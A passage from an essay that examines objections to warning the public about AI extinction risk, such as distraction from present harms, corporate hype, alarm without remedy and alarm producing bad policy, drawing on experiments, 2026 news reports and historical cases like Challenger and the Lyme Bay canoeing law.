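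One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such difference.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It doesn't show what happens after months of coverage, or how governments divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Officials have limited time, so work on superintelligence leaves them less of it for problems such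 as biased hiring software.

Another version of the objection is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that hype and investment may instead have led to the talk of extinction. ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster progress that followed made more people worry about extinction.

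Price sees no need to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk, since regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Outside audits, for instance, could look for both biased decisions and dangerous capabilities. Where money or time is limited, the right division depends on how large the risks are. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 25 percent, moving some attention away from present harms would be sensible. Doing so is a distraction only if the risk is much smaller, so calling it a distraction is not evidence that the risk is small.

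### Companies that gain from sounding powerful

The *Nature* editorial also claimed that portraying AI as all-powerful helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. If so, warnings from people at Anthropic or OpenAI may be a form of advertising.

Events in September 2026 fit this theory poorly. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier of AI, and that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Shares in AI companies fell that week, whereas an advertisement would normally attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale.

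The companies' private conduct is better evidence for the sceptics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company might sincerely want a slowdown that applies to its rivals too, but oppose inspections of its own work. Whether or not it is sincere, rules are still needed alongside its warnings.

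Commercial interests can also make people understate a danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. NASA officials who wanted to launch objected, and managers at the booster supplier overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about 1 in 100. AI companies have a reason to exaggerate the power of their products, but also to play down any danger that might delay a release. So we can't tell from their motives alone whether their estimates are too high or too low.

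A reader who distrusts the AI industry can ignore all of its estimates. Most superforecasters have no AI product to sell, and their median estimate still implies a 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction from AI each year.

### Alarm with nothing to do about it

Some people accept that the risk may be large but see no point in telling a public that can't reduce it. HSE raises the related problem that regulators who base decisions on unrealistic worst cases can overestimate risks and cause "undue alarm and despondency". This is a reasonable objection to frightening people, since losing sleep over superintelligence doesn't make anyone safer.

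People who can't reduce a risk themselves may still have reason to pay attention to it and support political action, because governments can do things that individuals can't. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Ministers asked for proposals, a public consultation showed support for new controls, and by April 1996 companies that provided certain adventure activities for young people needed a licence. The public couldn't make canoeing trips safer itself, but its concern helped to produce a law within three years.

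AI is harder to regulate because developers in several countries are competing. "We can't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, because China wouldn't. Martin says American companies are in a similar position, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also finds the industry fatalistic, believing that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. Many of its leaders therefore prefer "pacing" to a pause, hoping that a modest slowdown would give safety work time to catch up.

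If each side would slow down provided the other did, the obvious remedy is an agreement both can verify. Such an agreement may be impossible to reach, but governments are unlikely to attempt one if their voters have never heard of the problem. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" and said he is optimistic because humanity is more likely to rally as the danger grows. But that depends on people becoming concerned, and humanity wouldn't rally if everyone stayed calm because they expected it to.

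### Alarm that leads to bad policy

The canoeing law can also serve as a warning, because a critic could see it as an expensive reaction to one terrible accident. HSE notes that the historic risk of death from these activities was low, and that formal licensing is normally for things like explosives, nuclear installations and asbestos. HSE still regards the law, though, as a legitimate response to what society expects of people who look after children.

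Sunstein's warning that precautions create dangers too also applies here, because alarm might speed up AI development. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". A government that takes this view could respond to warnings that AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity by building it faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. They are particularly worried about restrictions that would burden some people much more than others.

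The possibility of bad policy is a reason to examine each proposal closely, including its effect on other risks, but it doesn't justify keeping the public uninformed. Laws written in a hurry after a disaster would probably be worse than ones people had debated beforehand. Some policies are also easier to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a requirement for outside audits or public reports of serious incidents if it turns out to be useless, but it would be much harder to end a race between two governments that each believe the winner will control the future.
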